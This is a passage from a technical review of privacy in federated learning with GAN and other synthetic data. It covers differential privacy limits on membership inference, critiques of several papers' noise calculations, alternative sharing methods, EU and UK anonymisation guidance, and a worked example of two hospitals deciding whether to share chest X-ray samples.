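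The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Any attack on a given patient sorts the possible sets of samples into those that make the attacker answer "member" and the rest. Let $S$ be the first group, $D$ the clinic's records with the patient and $D'$ the records without them. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

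$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most 0.27% of the members if ε = 1 and 14.8% if ε = 5, because the limit is the false-positive rate times $e^ε$ (about 2.7 and 148), plus δ. A δ of $10^{-5}$ adds only 0.001 percentage points. The last column of the table applies this limit to the insurer from the earlier example, who attacks 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom are in the clinic's data.

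| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Largest share of flagged applicants who are really members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 10 | no useful limit | 99.6% |

Guessing would give 0.1% and 1%. With ε = 1, the insurer learns very little about anyone. With ε = 5, it could be right about most of the people it flags, and with ε = 10, the definition permits an almost perfect attack. Real attacks usually do much worse than this limit. The limit applies to each person separately, so it covers even the most exposed patients, whom an average could obscure.

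The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of $n$ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/$n$, so δ must be far smaller than 1/$n$. For a client with 500 records, $10^{-5}$ is 200 times smaller than 1/$n$.

Differential privacy does not hide facts that do not depend on any single record, such as the typical width of malignant moles or the share of a clinic's patients who have cancer.

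### Clipping, noise and the budget

The usual way to train a GAN privately is to apply DP-SGD to the discriminator, the only network that sees real records:

1. The client draws a random batch of about $m$ real records, in which each record has the same small chance $q$ of taking part, and generates as many synthetic samples.
2. It computes the discriminator's gradient for each record separately.
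3. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, divides by $m$ and updates the discriminator.
5. It updates the generator as usual, using only the discriminator and random input vectors.
6. It adds the cost of the step to the privacy budget spent so far, and stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

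If $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$, steps 3 and 4 produce

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert_2 / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping with $C = 1$ shrinks a gradient of length 8 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Removing a record therefore changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$, and the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$.

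Choosing $C$ is difficult because a low limit discards much of the information in the discriminator's gradients, while a high one requires more noise. *DTGAN* (2021), a method for tables, notes that the best value changes with the network and the learning rate. It uses a loss function that keeps gradient lengths close to 1 and sets $C$ to 1. This idea comes from *GS-WGAN* (2020), where clipping distorted the gradients much less than in ordinary DP-SGD.

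Over a long run of $T$ steps, the total ε grows roughly in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, so taking four times as many steps about doubles ε.

The generator needs no added noise because it learns about the records only through the discriminator, which is already differentially private. By the post-processing property, the discriminator's privacy guarantee also covers the generator's weights and any number of samples drawn from it. This is an advantage over the informal measures, under which each extra sample can reveal more.

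The differential privacy guarantee no longer holds if the client uses its records again after training, for example to filter out generated samples that nearly copy them. The usual way of tuning hyperparameters also breaks the guarantee, because the client trains several GANs and keeps the one that performs best on its own data.

Retraining the GAN on the same records adds to the privacy loss. Suppose a PerFED-GAN client trains its generator with ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ in each of 100 rounds. Adding up the per-round values gives a total ε of 100. Tighter accounting, which treats each round as one release with Gaussian noise, gives about 14, which is still too high to limit an attack. The client would do better to train the generator once and draw new samples from it in every round, which adds no privacy loss. PerFED-GAN trains a classifier before the GAN, and that training would need clipping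 and noise too.

### SDA-FL's results and its noise formula

Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the discriminator's gradients in SDA-FL and compared the results with those from unprotected GANs. At ε = 5, the samples' FID worsened, and the final classifier's accuracy fell by 0.61% on MNIST and 2.59% on FashionMNIST, averaged over three runs. They reported a similar trend on CIFAR-10 without giving figures. These losses are small. With two classes per client, SDA-FL beat FedAvg on FashionMNIST by more than 13 percentage points, so the noise would cancel about a fifth of that gain.

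Li and colleagues call this budget strict, although ε = 5 would let the insurer be right about 60% of the people it flags. They did not attack the samples, so the protection rests on whether the noise really delivers ε = 5. They set it with this formula:

$$\sigma_n = \frac{2q}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n_d \log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the noise size divided by the length of the longest gradient that one record can produce, and $n_d$ is a number of training steps. The formula comes from *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018). It can guarantee ε only if the length of each record's gradient has a known limit and $n_d$ counts every step that uses the records.

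After each step, Xie and colleagues forced every discriminator weight into a narrow range around zero instead of clipping the gradients. They proved that this also limits the gradients if the data and the network's activation functions are well behaved. *Differentially Private GANs for Generating Synthetic Indoor Location Data* (2024) still describes the method this way.

SDA-FL uses a different GAN, WGAN-GP, which replaces the restriction on the weights with a penalty in the loss. Xie and colleagues had suggested that this penalty would suit their framework because it controls the size of gradients, but it controls how fast the discriminator's output changes with the image, and privacy depends on how fast the loss changes with the weights. The penalty also discourages large values without ruling them out. Li and colleagues describe no clipping of each record's gradient, so there is no known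 limit to scale the noise to. DTGAN uses a similar penalty, but only to choose the clipping limit, and still clips.

In the 2018 paper, $n_d$ is the number of discriminator steps between two generator steps, and it was 5 in the MNIST experiment. The proof covers only those five steps. Xie and colleagues extended the guarantee to the finished generator by post-processing, but the generator trained for 500,000 steps, and the discriminator trained on private images again before each one. Each image appeared in about 2,700 batches. In the paper's formula, ε grows with the square root of the number of discriminator steps, so counting the whole run would multiply ε by about 700.

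The noise is too small to guarantee the stated privacy even for one step. With ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the formula sets the noise to 1.6% of the longest possible gradient. A record that produced such a gradient would be easy to detect whenever it was in the batch. That happens in about one step in 900, but δ permits a failure only once in 100,000. Real gradients may be much shorter than this maximum, and the noise would then hide them better, but the formula does not guarantee it.

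*Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018) appeared at about the same time. It clips the gradients themselves and counts every iteration of the main loop, so the method was available.

Li and colleagues defined $n_d$ as the number of batches in the client's dataset, which covers only one pass over the data. An MNIST client had 6,000 images, and its GAN trained for 18,000 iterations, or about 190 passes with batches of 64. If δ is $10^{-5}$, the formula sets the noise to 0.14 times the limit, but counting all 18,000 steps would require about 1.5 times the limit. The reported accuracy losses of 0.61% and 2.59% therefore come from much less noise than ε = 5 requires, and the loss at a true ε = 5 is probably much higher.

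Even a correct calculation would cover only the samples. SDA-FL's clients also send classifier weights to the server in every round, without noise. A differential privacy guarantee for the whole exchange has to cover everything a client sends.

### A record, a person or a client

Differential privacy protects the unit in which $D$ and $D'$ differ, which is one record in SDA-FL and most private GANs. For a person with $k$ records, the guarantee weakens to about $k\varepsilon$, so ε = 1 per scan becomes ε = 30 for a patient with thirty scans, which is almost no protection. A hospital should therefore treat the patient as the unit by combining the gradients of all of a patient's scans and clipping the total.

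In joint training, the server can protect a whole client by clipping the client's entire update and adding noise to the average. If the clients are phones, this protects everything on one person's phone. If the clients are hospitals, it hides whether a whole hospital took part, which is far more than any patient needs and very hard to achieve with only a few hospitals.

Client-level differential privacy is not useful for a client that sends samples from its own GAN. The server would have to receive nearly the same distribution of samples whichever client sent them, so the samples could not help others learn about classes that only that client holds.

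Protecting individual records still leaves facts about the client exposed. Saleem and Fan, in *Private Data Synthesis from Decentralized Non-IID Data*, point out that a client reveals the size of its dataset if it sends as many synthetic records as it has real ones. They suggest adding noise to the count of real records before deciding how many samples to draw.

### Why small clients pay the most

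Suppose a clinic wants to release only the averages of 2,000 features over its patients, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. One patient can change each average by at most $1/n$, so the noise needed for a given ε is proportional to $1/n$. With δ = $10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise on each average is:

| Records | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | 0.0080 |
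| 50,000 | 0.0033 | 0.00080 |

With 500 records and ε = 1, noise of 0.33 hides almost any difference between kinds of mole. If the feature varies by about 0.2 between patients, the sampling error of the average is only 0.009. Increasing the number of records to 50,000 makes the noise a hundred times smaller but the sampling error only ten times smaller. For a small client, the privacy noise therefore adds much more error than the lack of data does.

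Training a GAN follows the same rule. The noise on an averaged gradient has size $\sigma C/m$, and the required $\sigma$ is roughly proportional to $m\sqrt{T}/(n\varepsilon)$. The batch size cancels, which leaves noise proportional to

$$\frac{C\sqrt{T}}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

For the same privacy guarantee, a client with 500 records needs a hundred times as much noise as one with 50,000 if both train for the same number of steps. The smaller client can reduce the noise by taking fewer steps, but then its generator learns less.

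The noise does the most damage to small classes, which are the ones receivers most need. For a class with a dozen images, releasing even 100 averages at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 on features that range from 0 to 1.

*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* tests the effect on images by adapting a diffusion model, pretrained on public images, to private data with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The paper compares adapting the model on pooled data with adapting it separately at each of 20 clients, and measures the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic images. On photographs of blood cells, accuracy was 80.06% with pooled data and 19.76% with separate clients. On ImageNette, a set of 9,500 photographs in ten classes, it fell from 58.37% to 22.18%. Each client had only about 500 images, and even a pretrained model could learn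 little from so few with the noise that DP-SGD adds.

### Training one private GAN together

Clients can share the cost of noise by training one GAN jointly. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, designed DP-FedAvg-GAN for phones. In each round:

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current generator and discriminator.
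2. Each phone trains the discriminator on its own images and on synthetic ones, and clips its total change to a fixed length.
3. The server averages the changes, adds noise and updates the discriminator.
4. The server trains the generator against the new discriminator, using no user data.

They wanted to find faults in data that engineers are not allowed to inspect. In their example, a banking app reads handwriting from photographed cheques, and an update wrongly inverts the images on half of the phones. They trained one GAN on phones where the app read handwriting well and another on phones where it read handwriting badly. The samples were poor, but good enough to show that the second group's images were inverted.

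Augenstein and colleagues simulated 3,400 users with 10 in each round, and added so little noise that ε was about 10 million. They also calculated an ε between 1.48 and 2.38 for 2 million users with 1,000 in each round, but did not train a GAN at that scale. With 1,000 users in each round, the server could add 100 times as much noise to the sum without making the average less accurate, because it would divide by 100 times as many users. Ten hospitals cannot copy this approach, because it relies on hiding each participant among a thousand others in every round.

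Saleem and Fan compared joint training with separate private GANs when clients hold different data. Their DP-FedProx-GAN extends DP-FedAvg-GAN with a penalty for moving a client's discriminator away from the shared discriminator, which limits how far clients with unusual data can shift it. For comparison, they trained a separate GAN at each client, using either record-level differential privacy or privGAN, which trains several generators to be hard to tell apart.

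The first experiments tested GANs without privacy protection on MNIST, split evenly over ten clients. Local training produced much worse samples than central training, and an attack that tries to recognise a set of training images was also less successful against it. In the original form of the attack test, random guessing is right half the time.

| Training, without privacy protection | FID | Attack accuracy |
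|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 12.2 | 77.1% |
| One GAN trained jointly | 16.21 | 72.8% |
| A separate GAN at each client | 40.80 | 68.8% |

The attack worked better when the samples were more faithful. Differential privacy lowered the success of every attack tested, and a smaller ε lowered it further, but these results appear only in plots, without true-positive rates at low false-positive rates.

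With privacy protection, joint training benefited much more from extra clients. With 40 clients on MNIST, it reached an inception score of about 7, compared with about 4 for the separate GANs. The score is higher when a classifier recognises the samples confidently and they cover many classes. Real MNIST images score 9.9. Separate GANs did best when each client held only three classes, because each generator had fewer kinds of image to learn, but their samples and discriminators were then easier to attack.

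By default, the separate GANs had ε = 4.01 for each record, while the joint GAN had ε = 64.11 for each client. Saleem and Fan describe the joint method's protection as strong because it covers a whole client, but a guarantee with ε = 64 is too weak to rule anything out. Only one of the ten clients took part in each round, so the server received that client's update with no others to mask it. The joint GAN's resistance to attack is useful evidence, but no meaningful formal guarantee supports it.

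Similar methods exist for tables. *Federated Learning for Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Leitner, 2023) trained a private version of CTGAN across clients holding health data. The samples were about as useful as those from a private CTGAN trained centrally. A table GAN needs to know the range and typical values of each column before training starts, and the method also limits what clients reveal in this step.

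### Adding noise to statistics instead

Recent methods often avoid training a GAN on private records. In *HeteroFedSyn* (2026), clients compute statistics of their tables, add noise, and send the results to a server they do not fully trust, which uses them to build a synthetic table. *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025) still trains a generator with DP-SGD, but the generator produces compact lists of image features instead of pixels. *FedHypeVAE* (2026) also generates such features and combines only clipped and noisy gradients across clients.

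**Class statistics decoded by a public network.** FedKT-CSD, the method in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, uses an autoencoder that anyone can download. Its encoder turns an image into 128 numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into an image. The exchange takes one round:

1. Each client encodes its images and clips each list of 128 numbers to a fixed length.
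2. For each class, it computes the sum of the lists, the sum of their pairwise products and the number of images.
3. The clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the totals over all clients.
4. The server adds noise to the two sums for each class and works out the mean and spread of the class.
5. It draws new lists from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and decodes them into labelled images.

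The method adds noise only once, after combining the clients' sums, so the result does not depend on how the records are divided among clients. On ImageNette at ε = 10, classifiers trained on the synthetic images reached 61.10% accuracy with 20 clients and 60.95% with 1,000. The noise grows with the number of features, and accuracy fell to 38.77% with 512 features per image instead of 128.

A membership inference attack on the method had an AUC of 0.501, no better than guessing, although a few records could still be exposed at that AUC. Accuracy on ImageNette was about 25% at ε = 1, rose steeply between ε = 3 and ε = 5, and was about 62% at ε = 10, compared with about 65% without privacy protection. The samples are thus nearly as useful as unprotected ones at ε = 10, but the formal guarantee there rules out almost no attack. At ε = 1, where the guarantee is much stronger, accuracy is not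 far above the 10% that guessing would give.

The server also has to be trusted, because it sees the exact totals before it adds the noise. If only one client holds a class, the total for that class is that client's own sum, and secure aggregation does not hide it. The method treats each image's class and the number of images in each class as public. The researchers describe an extension that adds noise to the counts to also hide whether a record is present, but they did not test its effect on accuracy.

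*Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026) uses secure computation to remove the need for a trusted server. The data measure how active each gene is in a patient's tumour. Hospitals treating rare cancers have few such patients, so if each worked alone, the noise added for privacy would badly degrade its synthetic data.

Each hospital splits every value into three random-looking shares and gives two of them to each of three computing servers. For example, it could split 7 into 4, 9 and 4, whose sum ends in 7. Two shares reveal nothing about the number without the third. The servers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by exchanging more random-looking values.

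The three servers work on shares of the hospitals' data. They sort each gene's values into four equal groups and count how many patients with each type of cancer fall into each group. They then jointly generate noise and add it to the counts, so no server sees an exact count or the noise. They decrypt only the noisy counts, and one server fits a statistical model to them and draws synthetic patients from it. This protects the hospitals if at most one server is dishonest.

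On 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer, a classifier trained on the synthetic data identified the type in 95.4% of real test patients at ε = 10. The same method run on pooled data reached 95.8%. The number of hospitals makes no difference, because the servers work on the combined data. With 979 genes, the computation took about seven minutes when the servers were assumed to follow the protocol, and almost six hours with protection against one that deviates from it. All three servers ran on the same machine, so a real network would add delays.

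The ε of 10 does not cover the group averages that the method publishes. To turn the four groups back into gene measurements, it releases the exact average of each group without noise. Filienko and colleagues inherited this step from the centralised method, and acknowledge that it has no differential privacy guarantee and may leak information. In their breast cancer data, each of the 978 genes has four such averages, each taken over roughly 218 training patients. If the genes were independent, the earlier formula for attacks on averages would give an AUC of about 0.93. A real attack would do worse because genes are strongly correlated.

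## Weighing accuracy against leakage, and against other ways to share

A client whose GAN samples reveal too much, or become too poor once it adds noise, can instead share its classifier's weights, its classifier's predictions on public images, a small condensed dataset, or part of a generator. It can also share only the names of its classes, which a public image generator can turn into pictures. Each option loses some accuracy and reveals something about the client's records, so the client should compare them before it trains a GAN.

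### Weights, predictions and condensed data

Shao and colleagues compared these options in one experiment. They divided SVHN and CIFAR-10 unevenly over ten clients, trained small classifiers for 1,000 rounds, and had a semi-honest server attack what the clients sent. In FedPAQ, a variant of FedAvg, clients round each number in the update to 4 bits. In FedMD and FedED, clients send predictions on a common set of public images. FedMD's clients then adjust their classifiers to match the combined predictions, while FedED's server uses the predictions to train its own classifier.

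The server ran a membership attack on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, where guessing is right half the time. It also tried to reconstruct training images by training a generator using what the clients sent. The table gives classification accuracy and membership-attack accuracy in per cent, before and after the clients added gradient clipping and noise to their training.

| Method | What clients send | Test accuracy, without / with noise | Attack accuracy, without / with noise |
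|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Weights | 66.81 / 61.19 | 65.50 / 52.11 |
| FedPAQ | Rounded weights | 58.82 / 56.66 | 57.13 / 51.30 |
| FedMD | Predictions | 47.51 / 38.91 | 51.75 / 50.78 |
| FedED | Predictions | 43.35 / 35.93 | 50.80 / 50.68 |

Shao and colleagues concluded that sharing predictions strikes a good balance between accuracy, privacy and traffic. But FedAvg with noise balanced accuracy and membership privacy better than FedMD, which shares predictions, did without noise. FedAvg was almost 14 points more accurate, and the membership inference attack on it was only slightly more successful.

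The noise had a standard deviation of only 1% of the clipping limit, too small to support a useful ε, and they reported none. It also did little against reconstruction. By FID, the images that the server reconstructed from FedPAQ and FedMD were slightly closer to the real ones with noise than without it.

Randomly cropping the clients' training images worked better than adding noise and took less computation. It raised FedAvg's accuracy from 66.81% to 73.15% and lowered the attack's accuracy from 65.50% to 53.45%. Cropping offers no formal privacy guarantee, but any client that trains an image classifier can easily try it.

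Synthetic data performed worst overall. Classifiers trained with it were less accurate than those that clients trained alone, and Shao and colleagues judged both its leakage and its traffic to be high. However, they tested no GAN samples. Their two synthetic-data methods were dataset condensation, which compresses a dataset into a few artificial images, and Mixup, which blends pairs of a client's own images. PerFED-GAN's clients, by contrast, did better with GAN samples than alone.

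The experiment also provides little evidence of how much synthetic samples leak. Shao and colleagues ran no membership attack on the condensed and blended images and assumed that an attacker would guess at random, although *GAN-Leaks* had already shown how to run such an attack using only the samples. For the reconstruction attack, Shao and colleagues treated the shared images as the attacker's reconstructions and computed their FID against the real data. By that measure, more faithful samples always leak more, so a generator that had learned only the population distribution would be rated as leaking the most.

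The traffic from sharing images depends on how many each client sends. A single upload of 4,000 CIFAR-10-sized images takes about 12 megabytes without compression. A classifier with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes per upload, so each client uploads about 4 gigabytes over 1,000 rounds of FedAvg.

### Classifiers that see only generated images

A federation may want to publish a classifier without sharing samples more widely. In *Federated Generative Privacy*, Triastcyn and Faltings (2019) tested whether training a classifier only on GAN images protects the people in the data. In their method, FedGP, the clients jointly train one generator, which then produces the classifier's training images. Each client keeps its discriminator to itself, and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the combined generator updates.

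They first measured accuracy on MNIST, with two digits per client. With about 2,000 images per client, the classifier reached 96.88%, compared with 98.76% for one trained centrally on the real images. With about 500 images per client, it reached only 83.26%, compared with 97.31%. The cause seems to be that each discriminator had too little data, because a single GAN trained centrally on evenly shuffled data supported 97.35% accuracy with the same total number of images.

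The privacy test used photographs of celebrities' faces and a model inversion attack, which searches for input images that a classifier strongly associates with a given output. Software detected a face in 25.5% of the images recovered from a classifier trained on real photographs, and in 1.2% of those recovered from a classifier trained on FedGP's images. It recognised the right person in 2.8% and 0.1% of cases, respectively.

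The 25.5% comes from a classifier trained directly on the real photographs, so the test does not compare FedGP with ordinary federated learning (FedAvg). The attacker also had only the classifier, not the generated images or the generator, which a participant in FedGP would have. Triastcyn and Faltings left out membership inference because it barely beat guessing, even against the classifier trained on real data. In Zhao and Zhang's test of knowledge distillation, a classifier leaked private images it had never seen, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of protection.

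Triastcyn and Faltings also estimated how much one record changes the generator's output. For each real image in a sample, they deleted the closest generated images, instead of retraining the generator without that image, and measured how far the output distribution shifted. The average shift was about 1% with 500 images per client. This is only an average, and it misses any influence a record has on generated samples far from it.

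### Images from a public generator

A client reveals far less if the generator has never trained on its records. In *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (Zhang, Qi and Zhao, 2023), clients describe their data in text and the server generates images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained on web images. In the basic version, a client turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a church", encodes it as a list of numbers and sends the list to the server. The server generates thousands of images per class and trains a classifier on them. Clients can then train the classifier further on their real images with four rounds of FedAvg.

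The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five clients. FedAvg ran for 200 rounds.

| Dataset | FedAvg, even split | FedAvg, very uneven split | Class names only | Class names, then four rounds of FedAvg, very uneven split | Real images in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 classes of photographs) | 79.2 | 51.6 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet100 (100 classes) | 49.4 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
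| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 36.6 | 35.0 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 48.3 |

Sending class names works equally well however unevenly the clients' data are split, because the server receives all the names at once. Much of the advantage over FedAvg comes from the public images used to train Stable Diffusion, which FedAvg did not have. The gap shrank considerably when Zhang and colleagues started FedAvg from a classifier pretrained on public photographs. A client should therefore compare against pretrained FedAvg before attributing the gain to the generated images.

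The method performs poorly when the public generator cannot produce images of the subject. On a dataset of quick line sketches, it reached 51.80% accuracy using class names alone, while FedAvg reached 78.93%. On X-rays, skin lesions and blood cells, it matched 200 rounds of ordinary FedAvg only after the extra FedAvg rounds. In those extra rounds, the hospitals share weights trained on private images, so they lose part of the method's privacy advantage. In a shadow-model attack on ImageNette, the resulting classifier still leaked less than FedAvg's at low false-positive rates.

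The class names reveal which classes a client holds. The basic version sends one phrase per image, so it also reveals how many records the client has of each class. Sending one phrase per class would hide these counts. Another version sends a caption of each private image, and a caption such as "an elderly man with a scar on his left cheek" can identify someone. FedKT-CSD, which has a public network decode noisy class statistics, is a compromise for data that class names describe badly.

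### Part of a generator

Some methods send part of a privately trained generator. In *ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025), each client trains a variational autoencoder. The client keeps the encoder, which compresses records into short codes, and sends the decoder to the server. The server draws samples from all the decoders and trains its own autoencoder on them.

A client that withholds its encoder can still leak data through its decoder, which generates the samples. In the experiment, five clients each held two MNIST digits, and one also had a few pictures of clothing, included as unusual records. Without further protection, that client's decoder also generated pictures of clothing.

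Gulati and colleagues tried two remedies, training with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and adding a penalty that keeps the decoder's output from changing quickly as the code changes. With either remedy, the autoencoder turned the clothing into ordinary-looking digits. They did not run a membership attack, so the test shows only that copies of these outliers had disappeared.

| Method on MNIST | Accuracy | FID |
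|---|---|---|
| Decoders, no protection | 74.25% | 81.91 |
| Decoders, penalty on rapid changes | 63.25% | 98.46 |
| Decoders, DP-SGD | 51.75% | 174.01 |
| FedAvg | 43.75% | 148.70 |

These accuracies measure how well a simple classifier can identify digits from the server's two-number codes. FedAvg's 43.75% comes from averaging autoencoders and does not mean that FedAvg fails at classification. It did far better in SDA-FL's experiments, which used it to train a digit classifier directly.

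The penalty has no useful formal guarantee either. Gulati and colleagues derived a bound for released samples that grows in proportion to both the number of samples and the number of rounds. With 10 rounds and 5,000 samples, the bound is 100,000 times a quantity that depends on the decoder's smoothness. It also applies to samples released with added noise, whereas the clients send the decoder itself.

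### Whether the law treats the samples as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a hospital would have far fewer duties when sharing samples that qualify as anonymous. Data protection authorities do not consider samples anonymous just because a model generated them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, with public consultation ending on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data count as anonymous if nobody relevant can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. If any of these tests fails, the holder has to examine whether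 people are really identifiable. The risk of identification does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant.

The EDPB mentions synthetic data in its discussion of inference. It also treats membership inference as a possible violation, giving the example of a dataset that reveals who belongs to a rowing club. To check whether an inference depends on someone's own records, it suggests regenerating the data without those records. If the inference still works, it rests on knowledge about the population and does not count. A membership attack tests the same distinction.

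One exposed person can be enough to make the whole dataset personal data. However, in one EDPB example, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of the guesses is right, and this does not count as a violation. An audit for legal purposes should therefore report whether an attack can identify particular people with confidence.

Whether data are anonymous also depends on who holds them. For a hospital that receives samples for its own research, the test is whether it could identify the patients, alone or with help from anyone it might pass the samples to. A server that only processes the samples on the clients' behalf has to treat them as personal data if the clients can identify the patients. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection but cannot replace it. Training a GAN on patients' records also needs its own legal basis, even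 if the samples are anonymous.

Clients cannot avoid these questions by sending weights instead of samples. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant. This test applies to classifiers, generators and decoders.

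British guidance is similar. According to *Synthetic data*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection authority, whether synthetic data counts as personal data depends on whether someone can infer the original personal information from it. The PHG Foundation's *Are synthetic health data ‘personal data’?*, commissioned by the British medicines regulator, found that regulators presume synthetic data from real patients to be personal data until the holder shows that the risk of identification is remote. The report warns that this caution may hold back research.

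Many technical papers omit this assessment. *FedGAN*, a 2025 paper on retinal images (separate from the 2020 method of the same name), states in its abstract that its samples comply with the GDPR and with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Its clients average both their generators and their discriminators, and the paper supports the claim only with a set of privacy measurements and the fact that the training images stay at each clinic.

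Those measurements do not support the claim. The researchers report that a membership attack was right 97% to 99% of the time, with an AUC of 1.0, and also that the method has an "effective" ε of about 1. These results are incompatible, because at ε = 1 and a small δ, no attack on equal numbers of members and non-members can be right more than about 73% of the time. An accuracy of 97% requires an ε of at least 3.5.

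The attack trained a classifier to tell real training images from generated ones. It used no real images from outside the training data, so it did not measure membership. Its near-perfect score means the generated images were easy to recognise as fakes, which fits their poor FID of 269 to 290. The paper therefore does not show how much its samples leak. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) takes the more useful approach of comparing known attacks on generators and samples with the legal requirements.

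### A decision for two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals want to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The small one has 138 X-rays and the large one 5,000, each from a different patient, and both have healthy and sick patients. They are considering exchanging GAN samples. The accuracy and audit results below are invented, but the method for weighing them would be the same with real ones.

The hospitals first measure how much accuracy they gain over training alone. If the small hospital tested on only 28 X-rays, one image would change its measured accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. It should instead split its data into five parts and train five times, each time testing on a different part left out of training, so that it tests every X-ray once.

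| What the small hospital's classifier uses | X-rays classified correctly, out of 138 |
|---|---|
| Its own X-rays | 105 (76%) |
| Its own X-rays with random cropping, starting from a public pretrained network | 112 (81%) |
| The same, plus 1,000 samples from the large hospital | 121 (88%) |
| The large hospital's classifier, trained further on the small hospital's X-rays | 120 (87%) |

The samples seem to add 16 correct answers, but cropping and the public network account for seven of them. The other nine may be due to chance. If the samples corrected 14 mistakes and caused five new ones, chance alone would produce a net gain or loss of at least nine about one time in 16.

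The large hospital has little to gain from the small hospital's samples. On 1,000 X-rays that it kept out of training, they raise the number its classifier labels correctly from 910 to 912, a difference too small to be evidence of an improvement. FedER's results suggest that samples from elsewhere can help a classifier on other hospitals' images, but that matters only if the large hospital wants to use its classifier on such images. The hospitals should therefore decide separately whether each will share samples with the other.

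Next, they list who would see the samples. Two hospitals don't need a server, so only the small hospital would see them. Some patients may have visited both hospitals, so the small one could have other X-rays of people in the large one's data and use them to look for those people among the samples. If the small hospital later publishes its classifier, outsiders can attack that too.

The large hospital then audits its generator, training it on 4,000 X-rays and keeping 1,000 as non-members so that it can measure low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack identifies 13 out of 1,000 members, where guessing would find about 10. But three of the 13 have the same rare implant, and several generated samples show it in the same position. Because one identifiable patient is enough to make the samples personal data, the hospital removes the three patients' X-rays and retrains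 the generator. It then repeats the audit, since other patients may now be the most unusual.

The same audit would be much harder for the small hospital. If it set aside 38 X-rays, a single false alarm would mean a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, and only 100 X-rays would be left to train its GAN. With 100 independent features and 1,000 samples, the earlier formula for attacks on averages gives an AUC of 0.75 for a typical patient of the small hospital and 0.52 for one of the large hospital. Sending samples would expose the small hospital's patients for almost no benefit to the large hospital, so the small hospital should send nothing.

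Last, they look for a simpler way to get the same accuracy. The large hospital could send its classifier once, which requires no GAN and does almost as well, but it has to audit the classifier too. If the best attack on the classifier finds 40 of 1,000 members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the samples are the safer choice. If training with random cropping and noise reduces the number found to about 10 without losing accuracy, the hospital should send the classifier instead of the samples. A public image generator is unlikely to be good enough here, given how it did on medical images.

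If sharing samples proves the better option, the large hospital sends 1,000 of them once, from the generator that passed the repeated audit, and the small hospital agrees not to pass them on. The small hospital would have data worth sending only if it treated a form of the disease that the large one never sees. A GAN trained on perhaps a dozen such patients would produce poor images and expose those patients' private information, so the doctors would do better to ask them for permission to share the real X-rays.
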